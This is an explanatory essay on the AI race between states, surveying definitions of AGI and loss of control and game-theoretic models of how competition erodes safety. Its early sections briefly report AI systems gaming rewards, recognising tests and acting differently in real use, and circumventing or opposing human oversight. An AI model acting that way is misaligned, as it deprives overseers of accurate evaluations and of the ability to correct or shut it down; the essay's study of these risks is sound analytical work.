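# Are States Ready to Race for Advanced AI, and What Would a Race Do to Safety?

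## What a race to advanced AI is, and what readiness would require

A race to advanced AI is a contest between states, above all the United States and China, in which each speeds up its work on artificial general intelligence or superintelligence for fear that another will build it first. In July 2025 the White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, describe the race against China as central to the administration's turn away from regulation. Supporters of racing think the first country to succeed could become so strong that no other could resist it. Critics answer that hurrying makes the systems more dangerous, and that the winner may end up with a system nobody controls. Much of the disagreement is about whether any government has the skill to run or oversee such an effort, and whether anyone should trust a government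 with the result.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as competent humans, though definitions vary. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, let each contributor choose a definition and found that most described AI that can do a broad range of valuable tasks at human level or better, with some autonomy. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, which requires a system to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. The difference matters because a government that meets the looser definition might declare victory while its rival keeps working toward the stricter one.

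Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every domain. US officials now often write "super intelligence", or "SI", for advanced AI in general, so the term in a government statement may refer to something much weaker. The usual account of how AGI would lead to superintelligence is an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over part of the work of designing their successors, the successors do that work better, and the cycle speeds up. The first state to go through one might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Arbel and Tokson, however, think shortages of hardware and electricity would slow the cycle and let competitors catch up.

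Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. In reinforcement learning, a central training method, developers reward behaviour that looks right as a proxy for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that good behaviour in training also reveals little about a system's goal, since many different goals would produce the same behaviour. The system could then act quite differently in use. Tests may miss this because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment to which more than 100 experts contributed.

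Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, but definitions differ on how severe it must be. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) follows the definition by Bengio and colleagues, which covers only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events from public information, gives a much broader reading, under which a chatbot that gets round a guardrail technically counts. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that even specialists rarely establish what control is before they discuss losing it. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, which means people can lose control to AI that is nowhere near superintelligent.

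*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust the systems or face competitive pressure. A race could therefore cause a loss of control even if no system resisted its operators.

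### Three contests with one name

People call companies' competition for customers, investors and staff an AI race. Governments take sides in this commercial rivalry. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, said it would count as winning if 80 percent of the world used American AI technology. Armed forces also compete to put AI into intelligence work, command systems and autonomous weapons, which they can do without AGI. The question of whether states are ready to race is about a third contest, in which states try to be the first to reach AGI or superintelligence.

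Analysts divide the field in other ways too. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races between the United States and China: to innovate, to bring AI into national security, to bring it into the economy, to supply the world's AI infrastructure, and a "race to the bottom" on safety that both should avoid. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) counts two, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. These races overlap because they involve the same firms, chips and models, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. The essay *counter considerations on ai arms races* observes that people spent years urging victory in "the AI race" without making clear whether they meant ordinary economic competition or a struggle for world domination.

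Unlike most economic competition, the contest for AGI has a supposed finish line. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody speaks of a GDP race, because no level of GDP ends the competition, whereas a decisive strategic advantage would. By their definition, an actor races to AGI only if it acts on frontier AI mainly out of a wish to get there before others. Such an actor avoids rules that might slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. Heavy spending alone is weak evidence of a race, since a government may spend for growth or prestige.

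They also set out four beliefs someone must hold for racing to make sense: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it will gain a decisive advantage, national security depends on who that is, and some other country is already racing or likely to start. A person can hold some of these without the others, for example by accepting that AGI is close while doubting that being first would bring a decisive advantage.

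### How fear speeds up both sides

International relations scholars speak of a security dilemma when one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure and provoke them to respond. Suppose two countries, A and B, each have an AI programme that would reach AGI in about ten years. Neither government wants war or has much wish to rule the other. Then A's intelligence service reports that B is building an enormous data centre. It may be for banks and hospitals, or for training a model beyond anything A has, and the two look alike in satellite images. A's leaders would rather waste money by speeding up unnecessarily than risk ending up at B's mercy, so they double their budget. B's analysts can think of no innocent reason for the increase, and B speeds up too, by the same reasoning. After a few rounds, both countries are five years from AGI instead of ten. Neither has gained on the other,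 and each has lost half the time it had to make its system safe.

This reasoning depends heavily on the belief that coming second would be ruinous. If A's leaders had expected any lead to fade within months, they might have thought that wasting the money was the worse mistake.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, compares the AI race to earlier arms races, in which one side's new weapons forced the other to keep pace just to maintain its position. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) treats competition in military AI as a security dilemma, even if "arms race" is the wrong name for it. But AI is harder to assess than ships or missiles, which inspectors can count. Rendall and colleagues note that estimates of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that civilian and military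 uses may be functionally identical. That hampers verification, or checking that a country is keeping an agreement, because inspectors would have to see its military and economic secrets.

Beliefs about a rival's technology can do damage even when they are wrong. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they expect the technology to do, whether or not it could do it. Arbel and Tokson go further and suggest that talk of a race can produce one, because each country sees the other's investment as aggressive, and both then take the responses as proof that the race was real all along.

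Fear might also lead a state to attack its rival's programme, though Rendall and colleagues are cautious about this. States have fought preventive wars when they feared being overtaken, but the leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and officials may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about speed. Kreps thinks the murky period before AGI is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race could steady relations between states. Brundage thinks the pace itself is the danger, because rivals in a hurry cut corners.

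### What a state would have to be able to do

Technical readiness is a state's ability to build or direct advanced AI, test it, secure it against theft and respond when it fails. Kahl and Mitre say the US government should do much of this.

A state that builds advanced AI itself needs very large quantities of chips, electricity, data and researchers. Directing a developer costs less but may be harder to staff, because officials must understand the developer's work well enough to give sensible instructions and to notice when the developer ignores them.

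Evaluation means finding out what a system can do, and tends to do, before it does harm. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for this work, and Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Having such an office is only a start, because testers also need methods that can detect when a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, and access early enough for their findings to change a decision.

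Security mostly means protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, and the methods that produced them. Anyone who steals the weights has the model, quite possibly without its safeguards. Arbel and Tokson consider AI models easier to steal than nuclear secrets, because they are kept in networked data centres owned by private companies. Such a theft defeats a state's purpose in racing, because the state has then paid for its rival's progress as well as its own.

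Readiness also requires the ability to respond to incidents. Someone has to detect that a system has escaped its limits, decide who may shut it down, and restore a safe earlier version if one exists. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its framework on the difference between extremely costly recovery and impossible recovery. This distinction is sensible because responders can regain control only in the first case, so the second has to be prevented. Kahl and Mitre want governments to rehearse such crises in simulations.

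### What would make a state fit to hold such power

Moral readiness is harder to measure. It concerns a state's fitness to hold and use the power that advanced AI might bring.

The state's aims have to be legitimate, and the first step is to say what it would do after winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that racing serves a nation's interest from the claim that the nation morally should race. If morality counts everyone's interests, the second claim requires that the nation's victory be much better for the world. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lasting military win would mean conquering the competitor, destroying its ability to do AI research or frightening it into permanent submission, and that a government considering this owes its public an open debate.

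Accountability depends on who can question, overrule and remove the people in command. Elections and courts normally provide these checks, but a race encourages secrecy, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home as well as deter them abroad. The character of leaders offers little protection. The Hoover Institution working paper describes both corporate and national leadership as "of mixed quality".

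Regard for outsiders matters because the risk extends beyond a state's own borders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. Most of those people might live in countries that have no AI programme, and they would have no vote in the countries that do. A state that took them seriously would at least tell them about the danger and count their deaths when deciding how much risk to run.

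The ability to stop is partly technical, but the political part is harder. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. A promise to stop is of very little use if it lapses whenever a rival catches up, which is when the security dilemma is strongest.

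### Three forms of state involvement

A government can leave the development of advanced AI to frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) and oversee their work. It can also contract with them for systems it wants, or run a national project. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. These approaches can coexist, and each has different requirements.

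| | Overseeing developers | Contracting with developers | Running a national project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build or direct | Legal power to demand information, set conditions and halt work | Staff who can write requirements and judge what arrives | Chips, power, researchers and managers under state command |
| Evaluate | Independent testers with access before release | Tests of the systems the state buys, for the uses it intends | Testers who do not answer to the project's chiefs |
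| Secure | Standards for company sites, and inspectors to enforce them | Vetted staff and protected sites for government systems | Secrecy and counter-intelligence for the whole effort |
| Respond | Prompt reports from companies and authority to order a shutdown | Contract terms that secure the supplier's help in a crisis | A response team inside the state, with no outside supplier to call on |

The moral demands on a government also depend on its role. A government that oversees a company can in principle stop it without giving up an ambition of its own. A government that runs the project has to restrain itself after committing its prestige and perhaps its strategy. A government that contracts for the system falls in between, because it wants the system delivered but is also supposed to refuse it if it is unsafe.

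### Four positions

Views on what states should do fall into four main groups.

- Race and win: the United States and its allies should reach superintelligence before China, because the first to arrive may be able to dominate everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose argument Rendall and colleagues set out in order to dispute it, adds that a healthy lead would leave room to slow down and get safety right.
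- Deter rivals from winning: a state need not come first if it can credibly threaten to stop a rival's bid for dominance, for instance by sabotaging its AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are its best-known proponents, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that carefully designed deterrence might have a place beside cooperation.
- Hold back by agreement: states should jointly limit or postpone AGI and superintelligence, since a system that nobody can control gives no power to the country that built it. Anthony Aguirre argues against building such systems in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the case that self-interest could bring countries to a moratorium.
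- Deny that states are racing: the rivalry is real, but it is not a contest to reach superintelligence first, and talk of a race misleads policy. Arbel and Tokson hold that there is no finish line, while Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the story.

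## Models of how racing lowers safety

Economists and game theorists have built formal models of how competition affects caution. These models are useful for checking whether an argument about racing is logically consistent and for finding the assumption it depends on. They cannot measure how dangerous AI is, because the level of danger is something the modelers assume.

### Racing to the precipice

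*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes the model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is c − s, so any increase in safety lowers its score by the same amount, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

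A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how bad it is to lose. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

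Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can, since its payoff from winning is simply s. But if it is too careful, the runner-up can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. To make up the gap, the runner-up has to set its own safety just below s − D, which is also the payoff it can then expect. If it stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s and the runner-up gets 1 − e, for an average of s(1 − e). Staying behind is at least as good as overtaking when

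s(1 − e) ≥ s − D,

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. Safety cannot go above 1, so the leader can afford min(1, D/e) and no more. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without spelling out the algebra.

If the gap is 0.2, the leader could adopt a fifth of all possible precautions and still tie with a rival that adopted none.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Runner-up's payoff, staying behind | Runner-up's payoff, overtaking |
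|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the leader in the middle row chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up would overtake, because it could get almost 0.3 by overtaking and only 0.25 by waiting. The leader is equally capable in all three rows. The chance of disaster falls from 80 percent to zero only because the runner-up cares less about losing. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

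### Why knowing more can be worse

Surprisingly, the paper finds that information about capabilities can raise the danger. In the model, capabilities fall at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, explains μ as how hard the AI is to develop relative to how hard it is to make fully safe. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, and skimping on safety gives little advantage.

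With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give no chance of disaster if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance is one in three. If every team knows both capabilities, it is five in twelve, or about 42 percent.

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' must base its decision on the average race. A small cut in precautions slightly improves its odds of winning but adds risk in every case where it would have won anyway, and at μ = 2 the gain does not justify the risk. When capabilities are public, some races are known to be very close, and in those the leader has to abandon most of its precautions. When teams know only their own capability, strong teams stay fairly careful because they are probably ahead. The serious danger then arises when a weak team wins, which can happen only if all the teams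 are weak.

Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, but private knowledge is sometimes more dangerous than public knowledge. With enmity of 0.2 and μ of 0.5, the same formulas give a 72 percent chance of disaster when knowledge is private and a 35 percent chance when it is public.

The model does not show that governments should avoid learning about each other's programmes, because its teams know the range of possible capabilities and never imagine the worst. In a security dilemma, ignorance makes each side assume that the other is further ahead than it is. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) summarises a contrary result from a 2022 working paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, which found that revealing capabilities publicly usually lowers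 risk. The exception was a very hostile race in which cutting corners all but guarantees victory.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

The formula gives some support to Aschenbrenner's 2024 case for a healthy lead, made in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. With enmity of 0.5, doubling the gap D from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8. The worst case is a dead heat, where D is zero and any enmity at all reduces the leader's safety to zero.

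However, the leader in the model uses its entire lead to take precautions, because it gains nothing by finishing sooner. A real government may well want the system sooner, for its armed forces or its economy. If it uses its lead to finish early, safety does not improve.

The leader's safety also depends on keeping its lead. Capabilities in the model never change, so no rival can catch up, but a real rival can hire away researchers or steal an AI system's weights. If theft cuts the gap from 0.4 back to 0.2, the leader's safety falls by half.

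How a state gets its lead also affects safety. If it speeds up and its rival does the same, D does not change. If it holds the rival back by sabotage or economic pressure, D may grow, but so may the rival's fear of losing. If D doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, the leader can still maintain a safety level of only 0.4.

How much a lead helps depends on how long full precautions would take, since D measures the lead relative to that time. If full precautions would take a year and the leader is three months ahead, D is 0.25. Against a rival with enmity of 1, the leader would then take a quarter of the precautions, leaving a 75 percent chance of disaster.

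Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing for a lead using a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which an AI is safe as long as its capability stays within the range that current safety research can handle. Developers who race pass through each level of capability faster, so they have less time to study the systems at that level and know less when they reach the next one. In Carlsmith's model, developers stay safe through restraint, which is the willingness to stop advancing when capability is about to leave the safe range. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on the safety research that both need.

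A supporter of racing could answer that a state with no lead cannot exercise restraint either, and the formula gives the same result at D = 0. But this makes a lead useful only to a state that has already decided what would make it stop.

### Buying a lead

A government might try to create a lead by paying for its favoured developer's computing power. Jensen and colleagues modelled competitors who buy computing power and divide it between performance, which raises their odds of winning, and safety, which lowers the odds of a disaster.

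A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can hardly compete any more and it can use its subsidized compute for safety. Smaller subsidies can make a disaster more likely, because the developer may use the extra compute mainly to build a more powerful system that is harder to make safe. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, since a government that can provide only a modest subsidy may end up with less safety than if it had done nothing.

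Subsidizing the more careful developer doesn't reliably improve safety either. Jensen and colleagues found that it works if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and if only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When the two developers' views are closer, the subsidy often lowers safety. The less careful rival may cut corners to stay competitive, and the more careful one may not be able to make up for it.

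In the model, the effect of changing the price of compute for everyone depends on how strongly better performance makes safety harder, a parameter called θ. If safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, doubling both compute budgets multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 1.41 when θ is 0 and by 0.71 when θ is 2. Under these assumptions, more expensive compute improves safety when θ is above 1 and reduces it when θ is below 1. Nobody has measured θ for AGI, so a government cannot use the model to decide whether to raise or lower the price.

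The equations were too complicated to solve directly, so Jensen and colleagues used a computer to search for equilibria (sets of choices that no competitor would want to change alone) across many combinations of values. They present their claims as robust observations rather than proofs.

### How many competitors?

In the *Racing to the Precipice* model with full information, extra teams make disaster more likely because they shrink the expected gap between first and second place. At e = 1 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. The main exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because more teams then make it less likely that a weak, reckless one wins.

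Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* using a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of doom rises.

They also find that above a critical number of firms, every firm keeps racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. This goes further than *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), which described a race to the bottom that could leave victory barely worth having. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win. The same reasoning would apply to a government that thinks superintelligence is a bad bet but expects its rival to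 build it anyway.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, additional resources may improve safety because each firm can work on both safety and speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in a public project designed to put safety before speed, since it could encourage private competitors to be more careful. Their argument does not support a national project whose purpose is to win.

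An earlier paper by one of the same economists, Polborn (2025), may be more relevant to a contest between two superpowers. It studies competitors who choose how far to pursue a dangerous activity, and opens with the example of the American and German atomic bomb projects of 1942. In his model, two competitors are enough to create the danger, and additional ones make everyone less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can last. The two papers reach different conclusions about the effect of a third competitor, but neither gives much reason to expect a race between two to be safe.

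### Short races, long races and regulation

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked how behaviour spreads when competitors copy whatever seems to work. In their simulations, 100 players meet in pairs and race through several development rounds. Each round pays a small income, and the last pays a large prize. Safe players bear a cost and move at normal speed. Unsafe players move s times as fast (s is a speed here, unlike in Armstrong's model) but risk a setback that wipes out all their earnings. They may also be caught and earn nothing for that round. A third strategy starts safe and then copies the opponent's last move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people also responded to what their opponents had done.

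In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else. Two players share it if both are safe or both are unsafe. Unsafe players win it s times as quickly, but each keeps its winnings only if it avoids a setback. Safety is therefore better for the group when the probability of a setback is above 1 − 1/s.

What spreads through the population is a separate matter. An unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, so recklessness remains attractive at much higher levels of risk. Safe behaviour prevails only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe players are one and a half times as fast, these formulas give three ranges:

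- Below a risk of 0.33, recklessness spreads and also pays better for the group, so Han and colleagues think regulation would do harm.
- Between 0.33 and 0.78, recklessness spreads although everyone would do better with safety, so regulation helps.
- Above 0.78, players choose safety without regulation, so it adds nothing.

Neither formula includes the chance of being caught. A player who is caught loses one round's income, which is small compared with the prize. Han and colleagues show that recklessness dominates a short race at a setback risk of 0.6, even when the chance of being caught is 50 percent in every round. To change behaviour in such a race, a regulator would have to make players risk losing the prize itself.

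In a long race, steady income matters more than a distant prize, so being caught matters more too. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) interprets being caught as customers rejecting an unsafe product. Recklessness becomes rare once either the chance of being caught or the risk of a setback is high enough. Players may be more cautious than is good for the group, and Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking under some conditions.

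That recommendation needs care because the "group" includes only the players in the race. Han and colleagues obtained similar results when setbacks also hurt rival developers, but the average still excludes people outside the race. If an accident could kill millions of outsiders, recklessness would benefit society under a much narrower range of conditions than it would benefit developers.

### Three laboratories and a common rule

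*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a working paper dated November, models the race in calendar time. Three laboratories advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its systems more capable. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. Safety knowledge accumulates monthly and makes all later systems less dangerous, so a slower laboratory knows more about safety by the time it reaches each level, but it also spends longer exposed to the systems it already has.

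In one model with three laboratories, a catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three. Otherwise, one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and arriving a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds against that rival by 2.5.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75.0% |
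| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No advantage in arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule sets the same research share for every laboratory, at the level that is best for the three together. Even a share of 0.06 percent allows some research, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. By the end of 69 months each laboratory has nearly 2,900 times as much compute as it started with, so 0.06 percent of that is more than its entire starting amount.

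Gan explains the difference by calculating how much a month's delay must lower cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period, to be worth accepting. Under the common rule, the threshold is 0.25 percent, just enough to make up for receiving profits later. For a racing laboratory, it is 8.3 percent, about 33 times as much. The laboratory bears only a third of the danger it creates, which raises the threshold to 0.75 percent, and the fear of losing the prize adds the remaining 7.5 percentage points.

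This is also why one laboratory achieves little by slowing down alone. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. The other two laboratories still create danger and want the prize. A joint promise to slow down would not hold without enforcement, since each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that competitors would follow a firm that credibly commits to caution. Gan finds that rivals' response depends on the size of the prize, and that they might speed up if the prize is small enough.

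Devoting more compute to safety reduces risk less when laboratories can still choose their own speed. When Gan raises every laboratory's safety share to 25 percent of compute, the racers put the other 75 percent into capability research and stop serving customers. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under a common rule with the same safety share. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety but does not limit speed, will not slow the race.

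All these figures come from a scenario. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplied the 18 months and the 75 percent as judgements in a worked example. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on capability research, and adjusted how strongly the prize motivates them until they did. The model's figures for the common rule also depend on a judgement about how much safety research achieves. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only add months of exposure, and there would be no reason to slow down.

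If the starting danger is 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, so racing still looks much more dangerous than following the rule. Below a starting danger of about 11.8 percent, the calibration no longer works, because laboratories would spend more than half their compute on capability research even with no prize for arriving first. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median answers of 5 to 10 percent. Those answers are not estimates for a full-speed race, but they show that the 75 percent baseline is far from a consensus.

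Another assumption is that each laboratory keeps the same pace throughout. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead models two firms that can change speed at any time, and finds that both racing and restraint can be stable at intermediate levels of danger.

### The assumptions that carry the results

All these models assume a trade-off between safety and speed. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* makes a weak version of this assumption, in which safety work may add some speed as long as other spending adds more. Rendall and colleagues think AGI is plainly faster and easier to build without regard for safety. But the trade-off may vary a lot between products. Jensen and colleagues point out that hardly anyone would buy a self-driving car that performed well but was unsafe, so its maker has commercial reasons to pursue both performance and safety. A state racing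 to build a secret military system would not have this commercial incentive.

Most of the models also assume that a catastrophe would harm everyone in the race. In Armstrong's model, this shared harm is the only thing that restrains the runner-up, who would otherwise drop every precaution to win. But in Gan's model it encourages haste, because each laboratory ignores the harm it does to the others. If each laboratory fully counted the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 percent. Leaders who thought they could survive a disaster in a bunker, or that it would mainly hurt the other side, would have less reason for caution than any team in these models.

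The size of the prize for finishing first affects safety the most. Gan's racers become far more careful if the value of a head start is halved. They then spend 8 percent of their compute on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 49 percent. If the value is doubled instead, they spend 95 percent and the chance is 81 percent. If Arbel and Tokson are right that rival states could catch up, governments have less to gain by hurrying than they think, but they will keep cutting corners on safety as long as they believe finishing first is so valuable.

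The results also depend on how far rivals can copy the leader. Gan finds that if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In Armstrong's model, making the teams equal has the opposite effect, because the winner takes no precautions when D is zero. The results differ because Gan's laboratories cannot reduce their safety share, while Armstrong's teams can always break a tie by being less careful.

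## Models of whether states would race, deter or hold back

The models of safety assume a race and predict how careful the competitors will be. Governments first have to decide whether to race, and their decision depends on what they think the winner would gain.

### What the winner would gain

The argument that AI could make one country dominant starts from the speed of progress. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think that AI could well deliver a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. A country that entered such a decade slightly ahead might soon have weapons its rival could not counter. The greatest worry is that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, which depends on some of a country's weapons surviving a surprise strike so that it can hit back. A country whose AI could find all of its rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or guide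 a missile defence that stopped every missile, would no longer need to fear retaliation.

The political scientist James Fearon disputes this in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He likens conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can hold out against a much stronger opponent. North Korea has 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet no major power can safely invade it. AGI might make a country vastly richer than its rivals, but the United States already has that advantage over North Korea and is still deterred.

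A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, airborne bombers and buried stockpiles almost at once. Nobody could rehearse it, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent planner could reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender can also make the strike harder in many ways, such as building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or hiding bombs in the attacker's own country. Fearon relays a suggestion that submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of enemy navies. His main exception is an AI that could control people's minds on a large scale, for which he has no countermeasure.

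But countermeasures take time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade, and AI might find new weaknesses much faster. This delay is a serious problem for any remedy that needs new weapons, but less so for decoys or better-isolated computers. Fearon himself accepts that a scramble to restore deterrence would bring its own dangers.

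Rendall and colleagues raise the more basic objection that humans guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon answers that if people may imagine any capability at all, they can no longer compare policies. He adds that racing for godlike powers wouldn't make much sense either, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

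Fearon's argument applies mainly to a nuclear power's vital interests. He allows that AGI might let the first country to use it in battle seize territory from a non-nuclear opponent, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Being first could therefore give a government a large advantage without making it dominant.

Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any lead short-lived. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects other states to stay close behind the United States because AI companies cannot yet stop skilled government hackers. However, he thinks the thieves' computing power would limit what they could do with a stolen system. If he is right, a lead in chips would last longer than a lead in ideas, and a theft would help a rival only if it happened before the leader had used its advantage.

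### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. The table ranks the four outcomes for each country from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A races, B holds back | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| A holds back, B races | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

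In the prisoner's dilemma, state A does better by racing, whatever state B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and end up with their second-worst outcome. In the trust dilemma, or stag hunt, A would rather hold back if it expects B to do so, and races only out of fear that B will race.

The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma differ only in whether a country would rather win a dangerous race unopposed than have nobody race. In a trust dilemma it would rather nobody raced, so good evidence that its rival will hold back is enough to persuade it to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, the country would learn from that evidence only that it could safely cheat, so an agreement also needs penalties.

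Opponents of a moratorium usually treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues, quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that stopping alone would give China an enormous advantage. But holding back alone is a state's worst outcome in both games, so the warning doesn't settle what the United States should do if it could be confident that China would stop too.

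Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from the belief, held by supporters of racing, that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. A rival that sees this coming has a strong reason to attack first, and hurried development makes it more likely that nobody controls the result. The race becomes more dangerous as the expected advantage grows, so racing for security defeats its own purpose. This argument works only for leaders who take both dangers seriously. A government that believes in decisive advantage but dismisses loss of control as science fiction may still prefer to race while its rival holds back.

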